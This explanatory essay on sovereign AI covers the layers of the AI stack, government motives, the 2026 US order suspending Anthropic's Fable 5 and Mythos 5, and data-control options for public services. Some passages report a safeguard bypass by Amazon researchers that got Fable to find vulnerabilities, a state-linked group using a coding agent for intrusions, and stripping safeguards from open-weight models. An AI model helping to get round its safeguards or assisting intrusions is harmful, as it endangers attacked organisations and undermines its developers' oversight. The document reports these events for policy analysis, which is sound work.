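# Arguments for sovereign AI: strategic autonomy, data control and economic capture

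## What sovereign AI means and who argues for it

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state can govern and keep running without another state's permission. Many countries have some of it, but almost none has it in full. Governments have taken up the idea quickly since 2023, largely because companies in the United States and China supply most of the advanced chips, cloud services and models that other countries use. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

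Definitions of sovereign AI differ in how much control they require. Robert Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, requires control over the whole life of a system, from collecting the data to governing its use. He concludes that, on a strict reading, China is arguably the only country that qualifies, though the United States comes close because it can pressure the foreign suppliers it needs. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the think tanks Brookings and CEPS, judge full control infeasible for almost any country. They instead describe a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to decide for itself. Both think tanks take donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which stand to lose customers if sovereign AI succeeds, but the supply chain supports the report's judgement.

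### The layers of the AI stack

An AI service depends on several layers, known together as the AI stack: energy, chips, data centres and cloud, data, models, and applications. A country can have some of these layers but not others. For example, a government could run Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on several thousand Nvidia chips in a data centre on its own soil. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) and run it on their own machines.

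| Layer | What full control would take | What the country in the example has |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Enough domestic power and grid capacity for the data centres | Control, unless it imports its fuel or electricity |
| Chips | Domestic design, domestic factories and the machines inside them | The chips already delivered, and no say over the next shipment |
| Data centres and cloud | Sites and software that no foreign company can switch off | Control if a domestic company runs the site, much less if an American one does |
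| Data | National datasets for training, and a say over who can read users' data | Its own datasets, with the same doubt about the operator |
| Models | The ability to train competitive models at home | A lasting copy of one model, and no claim on its successor |
| Applications | Domestic developers who build and maintain the services people use | Control over whatever its own engineers build |

Chips are the hardest layer to make sovereign. Dale puts Nvidia's share of the world market for AI processors at around 80%. Nvidia designs them in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the type that prints the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65% of the cloud market in 2024. Dale also found that foreign investors help fund almost every big data-centre project in the European Union,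 which undermines sovereignty if those investors control the key decisions.

If Washington stopped all chip exports tomorrow, the country in the example could still run Llama, because the parameters are stored on local disks. This assumes that nothing else in the data centre needs a foreign company's cooperation. The country's AI capability would suffer later, as chips failed without replacement, demand outgrew capacity and better models appeared elsewhere.

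### Three distinctions

Much of the disagreement about sovereign AI comes from people using "sovereignty" to mean different things. The country in the example has a good deal of inference sovereignty, the ability to run capable models on infrastructure under national control, regardless of who trained them, but it has no training sovereignty, the ability to train competitive models at home.

The Washington think tank CNAS, which published *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), keeps an index of government-backed sovereign AI projects. Where the base model is known, most of the national models in the index are foreign open-weight models that a local team has fine-tuned, or trained further on its own data. Three-fifths of those foreign bases are American, and Llama is the most common. About 40% of model projects now start from scratch, a new high, which CNAS attributes to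 fear of losing access to foreign providers. All of these lag far behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts are a crude measure of ability, and a smaller model can still do useful work. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned model now translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

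Data localisation also differs from data sovereignty. Data localisation requires data to be stored inside the country. Data sovereignty is effective legal and technical control over who can read and use the data, wherever the supplier is based. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel companies with headquarters in the United States to hand over data that they store abroad. If Microsoft runs the data centre in the example, an American court may be able to order it to hand over files even though they are all stored inside the country. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, reports growing concern about the act even among American allies, and cites a Canadian government white paper of November 2025 that warned of foreign legal claims on data stored in Canada.

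Strategic autonomy is the ability to act on one's own decisions despite depending on others, and it falls well short of self-sufficiency. A country can gain autonomy by keeping several suppliers, holding stocks, or making something its suppliers cannot do without. In Tanner and colleagues' version, "managed interdependence", a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, spreads them across partners, and insists on technical standards that let it switch suppliers. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) similarly advises the government to build public-service technology with other countries and drop "hopeless attempts at autarky".

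Being indispensable does not free a country from outside pressure, though. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that every advanced chipmaker needs, but those machines rely on American components, and American pressure has kept ASML from selling the most advanced ones to China.

### From an investor's essay to national policy

States claimed control over digital technology well before anyone spoke of sovereign AI. As Tanner and colleagues recount, Beijing set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper, and the European Union later made digital sovereignty part of its plan to regulate the online economy. In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth applied the idea to machine learning. He predicted that its economic and military value would draw governments into an arms race, in which they would back national champions,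 block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. Hogarth asked whether Britain should have stopped the sale and whether it might still reverse it.

Hogarth called nationalism "a dangerous path" and hoped that AI would become a global public good, but he thought smaller countries would have more influence over how that happened if they first protected companies of their own. He also argued that Germany, Singapore or Canada could in theory compete head to head with the superpowers, because he estimated that the leading companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compute, which is small beside a government budget. But by 2026, according to CNAS, most countries had accepted that building a competitive model from scratch was unrealistic.

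The phrase "sovereign AI" is popular mostly because of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. By Dale's account, he began promoting it on an earnings call in November 2023. In February 2024 he promoted it at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to Brian Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own report of the event, he told officials that every country needs to "own the production of their own intelligence". His advice to the leader of a developing country was to build infrastructure and put the national language and culture into the country's own model, which he described as "not that costly" and "not that hard".

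Nvidia sells the chips that go into that infrastructure. By May 2024 it was presenting sovereign AI to investors as a "multibillion dollar" line of business, according to DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024). This commercial interest may have shaped the definition, though it does not make the argument wrong. *What Is Sovereign AI?*, a post by Angie Lee on Nvidia's blog, defined the term as a nation's capability to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". A country that bought every processor from Nvidia could meet that definition. Nvidia has since reworded its Dubai post, which now refers to "AI adapted for each country" and no longer mentions "sovereign AI". In July 2026, DataCentreNews UK reported that the company was advising governments to create locally owned "AI factories", its name for data centres that train and run models.

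### What governments say they want

In an August 2026 analysis, CSET groups governments' reasons for pursuing sovereign AI into three motives. National interest covers security and prosperity, including protecting domestic industry and jobs. Technological sovereignty covers control over sensitive data and critical infrastructure, and less reliance on foreign technology. Soft power covers influence through standards, values and culture, and the wish to avoid living under those of others. CSET acknowledges that the motives overlap, and most governments have more than one.

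British ministers have defined sovereign AI in several ways. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Feryal Clark (2025) called it the ability to "access, influence or control" the development and deployment of critical capabilities. The "or" makes this a weak test, because access alone is enough, and a government can get that from a dependable subscription to an American model.

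In December 2025 Liz Kendall (2025), then technology secretary, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in writing that sovereign capability was about ensuring that the UK has "what it needs to become a global leader in AI". This definition frames the national interest in economic terms. Her answer covered start-ups, hardware and free compute for researchers, but not the risk that a foreign supplier might withdraw.

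Four months later the emphasis had shifted to dependence. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Kendall (2026) said that AI sovereignty for Britain meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities" and was "not about isolationism". She contrasted this with the approach of countries that want to build the whole stack. She proposed that Britain gain leverage by becoming an "indispensable partner" in the technology of others, roughly as the Netherlands already is in chipmaking.

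Members of Parliament have had little success in getting a more exact definition. When the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, pressed the government again, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) responded with a list of programmes under the heading of defining sovereignty. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government has declined to list the country's sovereign capabilities, citing national security. The government's own science advisers have urged it to draw up an AI sovereignty plan, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*, and they define the goal in terms of having enough influence.

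France is CSET's example of technological sovereignty. CSET quotes President Emmanuel Macron, who complained at a Paris summit in November 2025 that only Europe has "a non-European preference de facto" and called for public buyers to favour European suppliers. French policy backs domestic firms such as the model developer Mistral. But Mistral is building its data centres in partnership with Nvidia, so even the most assertive of these four governments is seeking more control at some layers while still buying American chips.

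CSET finds all three motives in India. The government's IndiaAI Mission invokes "tech sovereignty" and pays for compute, datasets, start-ups and training, while much of the country's cloud computing runs on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. CSET lists Singapore under soft power. Singapore's National AI Strategy comes close to arguing against sovereignty in the strict sense, as it says the country must "connect to global networks" and "pool resources among the like-minded". The soft-power label seems too narrow, because Chatham House compared the same strategies and found that both Singapore and India want AI mainly to improve public services.

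Singapore has also funded SEA-LION, a family of models that handle Southeast Asian languages better than American models do. A country can often meet that kind of aim without training sovereignty, by fine-tuning an open-weight model. CNAS lists Singapore among the countries with a project built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

None of these four governments is asking for self-sufficiency. South Korea comes closer. Chatham House reports that the country's lead strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government.

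### How far governments have got

CNAS counted one sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026. Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. Infrastructure, meaning data centres and schemes that give local users compute, made up 80% of these new projects, up from 62% in the previous six months. Data projects made up 5%. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes in all three of compute, models and data. Of the countries in the index, 40% are backing a single project.

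A count like this gives a regional language model the same weight as a national supercomputer, and it includes some projects that are not yet running. It is a better measure of how widely governments have adopted the idea than of how much control they have gained. Given who makes the chips, most of the new data centres will probably leave their owners in about the same position as the country in the example. *Navigating AI Sovereignty*, from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, asks whether Britain's spending adds up to sovereignty or to "managed dependence".

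The case for going further rests on three arguments. The argument from strategic autonomy is that a foreign supplier or its government can cut off AI that a country's economy and national security rely on. For example, two leading models became unavailable worldwide in June 2026 after a US order. The argument from data control is that sensitive records and public services should not depend on systems that foreign companies run under foreign law. The argument from economic capture is that a country which only buys AI loses the profits, skilled jobs and tax revenue to the countries that make it.

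## Strategic autonomy: the argument that foreign suppliers can cut off access

The argument from strategic autonomy has four premises:

1. AI is becoming essential to the economy and to defence.
2. The best models come from two states, the United States and China.
3. Those states can withdraw access, and sometimes will.
4. A country with AI capability at home is less exposed when they do.

If all four hold, a government has a reason to pay for domestic AI even when foreign AI is cheaper and better. Most of the disagreement is about whether domestic capability reduces the exposure.

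### Why a country might need frontier AI

The most detailed case for needing frontier AI concerns cyber security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. Its main example of an attack is one disclosed in November 2025 by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to target about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

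Defenders can use the same abilities. In July 2025 a Google agent called Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about. Developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. A country that loses access to frontier models could therefore end up with weaker tools than its attackers, who can misuse ordinary commercial accounts or strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

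The need is less urgent than this suggests. Anthropic is the only source for the account of the Chinese campaign, and most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think a poorer state would almost certainly gain more protection by fixing those failings than by training models. They add that much defensive work, including sorting logs and reviewing code, does not need the best model.

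But AI models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete its simulated attack on a company network. By July the strongest closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, were completing a different simulation, with 32 steps, in six or seven attempts out of ten.

For the wider economy, the premise is more of a forecast. Firms that lose access to a leading model become less productive than foreign competitors that still have it, but how much less depends on how good the next-best model is.

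### Two producer states

The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the August 2026 update of its index. The American share is five times China's, according to CSET's figures. CNAS relies on an estimate the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025, so the exact shares may have changed. Companies in the two countries have also developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

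South Korea is among the more successful AI developers outside the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a Korean ministry's count of "notable" models produced in 2025, in which the United States had 59, China 35 and South Korea eight. The cost of training frontier models makes it hard for other countries to catch up with the two leaders.

Relying on both American and Chinese models is safer than relying on only one country's, because a country that loses access to American models can turn to Chinese ones. This only works while China keeps releasing them. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models.

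### Chokepoints and the GPS precedent

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a well-known theory of how supplier states can cut others off in their 2019 work on "weaponised interdependence". They argued that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can deny others access (the "chokepoint effect") or monitor the traffic (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure.

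Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hubs are a handful of models and the cloud services that run them. The chokepoint effect is the one that matters for autonomy, since the panopticon effect concerns foreign access to data. The theory also predicts that a government will weaken a chokepoint by using it repeatedly, because coercion drives customers away.

Satellite navigation shows that customers may leave a supplier even if it hasn't cut them off. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite its long alliance with the United States, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

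Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are even less credible for AI, because the models belong to private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. The satellite navigation precedent explains why allies want alternatives, but it is a weaker guide to whether they can build them, because a model can fall behind its rivals within months, while a navigation system stays useful for decades with maintenance and replacement satellites.

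### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was made generally available. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cyber security. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of their report.

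On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

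The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

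It was also the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Commerce's previous position was that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its powers.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that one of those models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order did little to stop attackers from finding such flaws.

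Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the approved organisations were American. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days.

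On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the length of its shutdown at 18 days. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to foreign partners.

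### Reactions, and how much the case proves

OpenAI's customers faced a similar restriction before the first one had ended. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that Commerce cleared the models for public release on 9 July. British users had to wait until then.

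According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called the shutdown "another wake-up call" for Europe.

In July, a report by Britain's Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited both restrictions and said that the country risked having its AI "cut off at the whim of its partners". According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the committee also criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, which Kendall had promoted in April. It asked ministers to explain how they would balance domestic capability against dependence on trusted partners and wider alliances, Pinsent Masons reports. The criticism of leverage seems fair, at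 least for a sudden cut-off. Leverage helps a government negotiate, but users in allied countries lost Fable without warning.

The episode is strong evidence that the United States can withdraw a leading commercial model from the whole world, including allies, within hours and without published criteria. It is much weaker evidence that Washington would cut off an ally on purpose. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The order targeted one company's models, and Americans lost access to them too.

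The shutdown was also a mild test of dependence. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and users still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. Eighteen days is too short to show how a country would cope with losing every American model for a year, or whether Washington would accept the commercial cost of a long ban. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

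Woodward and Rogoyski argue that what happened in June is unlikely to be an aberration, because governments tend to reuse tools they have already tried. The GPT-5.6 restriction two weeks later supports their argument, although OpenAI described it as temporary.

The shutdown may do lasting damage to trust even if it never happens again. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares it with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which broke while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The United States reformed its practices afterwards, but European distrust persisted, and the EU's top court has since struck down two data-transfer arrangements between the EU and the United States.

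### Whether domestic capability reduces the exposure

The main objection to sovereign AI as a remedy is that it moves the dependence to another layer of the stack. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those projects involve an American company.

Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects, and 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model use Llama. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another".

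The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in the August update, and such projects make up about half of those added since January, though some may have partners they do not disclose. Even ambitious national efforts still buy American hardware. Japan's Noetra, a consortium developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

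The objection is right that the dependence shifts to hardware, but not all dependence is equally dangerous. Anthropic's customers lost Fable within hours, whereas a halt to chip exports would take effect slowly and leave a country time to negotiate or find another supplier. Depending on foreign hardware instead of a remote service therefore reduces the risk, though it falls far short of independence.

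Open-weight models make the gain larger, because no government can switch off a model that another country has already downloaded. The fallback is only as good as the model, though. The British and American government bodies that test AI measured one in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They examined Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest open-weight model, in July 2026, just before it released the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski set out the results:

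| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed, on average, in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Vulnerabilities in a browser engine, out of 41, that the model exploited to run code of its choice | 0 | About 20 |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the simulated attack. The testers ran the closed models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. The tests measured skill at attacking, but defenders need many of the same skills to find flaws first. On this evidence, a country that fell back on Kimi K3 would keep a capable general-purpose model but lose a lot of ability in cyber security, the field where the case for needing frontier AI is strongest.

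A fallback also needs hardware. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked AI processors. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, maintain enough domestic computing capacity to run them, and regularly practise switching over. They estimate that enough capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

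American policy could still weaken open-weight models as a fallback. In July 2026, reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to publish a joint defence of open weights, which argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week. If the United States restricted which open models its allies may use, both an ally's main supply and its fallback could depend on American decisions.

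The US government also has some control over the chips that Chinese developers use. In 2025 it required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then reversed the decision. Such restrictions could delay or prevent better models, though they would not delete weights that a country already holds. Downloaded weights therefore protect a country well at the start of a cut-off, but less and less as it continues and the stored model falls further behind newer ones.

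### Access guarantees, pooling and the American offer

A state that cannot train frontier models may secure its access better by negotiating with supplier states than by trying to build its own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to seek assurances like those they already use for energy and defence supplies. The supplier state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before doing so, exempt them where possible and offer remedies if it cut them off. The G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced AI in June.

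A government that guarantees access can later break its guarantee. Europe built Galileo despite its long-standing alliance with the United States. A guarantee is more credible if breaking it would hurt the government that gave it, so guarantees work best for countries that have some capability of their own or supply something the United States needs.

Middle powers could get more of both by pooling their resources. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs, computing infrastructure and stocks of chips, while each country keeps control of its own applications. Their governments would commit to buying from the shared effort and open their public tenders to one another's suppliers. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, far more than the €10 billion of public money available for the EU's new AI data centres.

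The three also supply memory chips, lithography machines and materials that American companies depend on. Woodward and Rogoyski propose using such strengths as leverage in negotiations over access. Brookings warns against using them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation the coalition is trying to avoid.

Brookings estimates that a credible pooled effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. Europe's record of joint projects is mixed. Airbus succeeded with binding orders from its first customers and a single company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, an attempt at a shared European cloud, had neither and never produced a rival to the American providers.

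Another route is to get sovereign AI from the United States. The Trump administration has a programme to export the "full AI technology stack", and in February 2026 its science policy director, Michael Kratsios, offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. Kerry thinks the June order badly damaged that programme, because Washington was promoting American AI abroad while denying its best models to every foreigner. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects the order to push much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

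The United Arab Emirates secured American support for a vast AI campus after accepting export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Washington may also want exclusivity from the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, its initiative for secure AI supply chains. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from also joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones, but it could not establish whether officials would send the letter. Brookings fears that this wording could cover a middle-power coalition as well as Chinese-led groups.

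The autonomy a country gains from an American-built data centre also depends on who operates it. If an American company has to authorise its use each day, the country is about as exposed as Anthropic's foreign customers were on 12 June.

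## Data control and public services: the argument that sensitive uses need domestic control

A supplier that never cuts off service can still see much of what its customers do. When an official asks a model to summarise a taxpayer's file, the file, the question and the answer all pass through the operator's machines and may stay in its logs. This exposure is the starting point of the argument for domestic control. A foreign operator must obey its home government, even about data it stores in the customer's country. Contracts and encryption reduce the risk that it will have to hand over the data, but they don't remove it. If the state runs the model itself, no foreign company holds the data, so no foreign court can order one to hand it over.

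That last step is close to true by definition, although hackers and dishonest staff remain a risk. The strength of the argument depends mostly on how likely a foreign order is and on what a state gives up by doing without the supplier.

### What a supplier can read

In May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that her company's contracts bar it from using public-sector customers' data for advertising or commercial insight. The record of that session, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), also contains sworn evidence from Google and Amazon. But a court order can override such contractual limits.

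Encryption limits what a supplier can do with customer data, but it works better for storage than for AI. Customers can store files in encrypted form and keep the key themselves. But because a language model has to work on the words themselves, the system normally decrypts a file before the model processes it, leaving readable text in the memory of a machine the supplier runs.

According to a French Senate report on a bill about public cloud contracts, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers encryption insufficient even for storage, largely because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. Microsoft now lets customers hold their keys outside its cloud, which deals with that weakness for stored files. To protect data during processing, suppliers offer confidential computing, in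 which the hardware isolates data from the people who operate the machine. Amazon told the inquiry that its Nitro system prevents its own operators from reading customers' data. If this works as described, an order for Amazon to hand over data would yield little. But the customer still has to trust hardware and software that the supplier designs and updates.

### How American law reaches data held abroad

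The CLOUD Act covers any company incorporated in the United States and every company it controls, according to the National Assembly's report on the same bill, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Latombe, 2026). It applies to any data in the company's possession, custody or control, so an American company can't escape it by setting up a French subsidiary. Richard thinks it can also reach non-American companies that have American customers.

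The Act doesn't allow bulk collection, because an American judge must issue a warrant, which requires reasonable grounds to think the data contains evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction. Suppliers can also contest an order in court, and Microsoft says it always does. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only under an international agreement. A supplier could therefore face an American order to disclose a file and a European rule against disclosing it, and its customer can't be sure which one the supplier would break.

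Like the United States, the EU gives authorities this kind of reach. De Bilbao pointed out that a 2023 EU regulation lets authorities in one member state order a cloud company to produce evidence wherever it is stored.

A government has more reason to worry about section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allows American intelligence agencies to collect the communications and cloud data of foreigners abroad from American providers without an individual warrant. The EU's top court struck down the second transatlantic data agreement in 2020 partly because of such surveillance. The current agreement, from 2023, has survived one challenge, which Latombe brought. France's Court of Auditors says the agreement makes commercial transfers easier but is no barrier to American extraterritorial law.

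The best-known evidence on this question is one answer from Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whom the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists as a witness on 10 June 2025. Senators asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it", according to the Sénat's summary of the inquiry's report, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*.

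Carniaux was describing what the law allows and did not say that it had happened. De Bilbao testified a year later that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority. Amazon's witness said that no request, including secret ones, had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google's witness was less reassuring, saying that American law stops the company from discussing FISA requests, that its published figures are broad ranges such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff know nothing more precise.

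On this evidence, a tax office that uses an American cloud faces a risk that is probably small but it cannot check for itself. Britain can hardly say that it has weighed this risk and accepted it, because it has made little attempt to estimate it. In March 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament in a written answer that his department had made no central assessment of the CLOUD Act's implications for government data, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*. Individual departments may have made their own assessments.

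### A tax office with four options

Suppose a tax office wants a model to answer staff questions about taxpayers' files. It could subscribe to a foreign company's online service, use that company's data centre inside the country, rent a "sovereign cloud" that a local partner runs on the foreign company's technology, or run an open-weight model on state servers.

| Option | Who can read the data | Who may have to hand it over | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
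|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign online service | The office and, in most cases, the supplier | The supplier, to its home state | The supplier | The supplier or its home state, within hours |
| Supplier's data centre inside the country | The same, unless technical controls keep the supplier out | The supplier, to its home state or the host state | The supplier | The supplier, its home state or the host state |
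| Sovereign cloud with a local partner | The office and the partner's staff | The partner, to the host state | The office if the model is open-weight, otherwise its developer through updates | The partner at once; the foreign company slowly, by stopping updates |
| Open-weight model on state servers | The office's staff and contractors | The office, to its own state | The office | The office or its own state |

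Moving from the online service to a local data centre satisfies a data localisation law but changes little else. The host government gains some power, since it can send police to the building, but it can't run the service without the supplier.

Bringing in a local partner gives more protection from foreign legal orders. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, a cloud built on Google's technology, and Google has only an observer's seat with no vote or veto. An American order to Google shouldn't reach data that Google neither holds nor controls. S3NS has obtained SecNumCloud, a security certificate from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, that requires protection from non-European law.

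The remaining weakness is maintenance. General Marc Boget, who runs computing for the French police and gendarmerie (a military police force), warned in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 39* (2026) that S3NS could quickly become obsolete and vulnerable if Google stopped sending security updates. The Senate inquiry rejected a similar cloud, Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini run on Microsoft technology, because it leaves France dependent on an American supplier that could withdraw. That judgement seems too harsh for an office whose main worry is confidentiality, because the arrangement removes most of the legal exposure and the service would decline slowly rather than stop suddenly if the supplier withdrew.

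France's tax administration runs its own systems. Its head of computing, Tomasz Blanc, told the same hearing that the administration had refused the big foreign clouds because of American extraterritorial law and had built its own cloud, Nubo, from free software. Nubo hosts about a quarter of the administration's systems. The administration also runs open language models on its own processors, in its own data centres, and can swap one model for another. The most visible result so far is the search engine on the national tax website. Blanc would consider a proprietary model, such as one of Mistral's, if he could switch back to an open one later.

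Even this falls well short of full control. The old programs that calculate France's taxes still run on IBM mainframes, which cost €4.5 million in 2025, and Oracle's databases cost another €8.5 million a year. Almost all the hardware comes from Asia or the United States. Few tax offices could match Blanc's computing staff of 5,000.

Boget won't put sensitive police data even in a certified French cloud, because he can't supervise its private-sector staff and they might take bribes. By his standard, the state's own personnel must run the servers, and domestic ownership alone isn't enough.

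### What companies sell as sovereignty

Most governments will buy something between these options. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, surveyed what is for sale in a July brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. They sort the products of Microsoft, Google and Amazon into three tiers:

- **Clouds with added controls.** The American company still owns and runs everything, but software keeps the data within a chosen territory and restricts access to it. This delivers location. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR, which the brief reads as an admission that American jurisdiction remains.
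- **Partner-run clouds**, such as S3NS and Bleu. These change the jurisdiction as well as the location, while the technology stays with the vendor.
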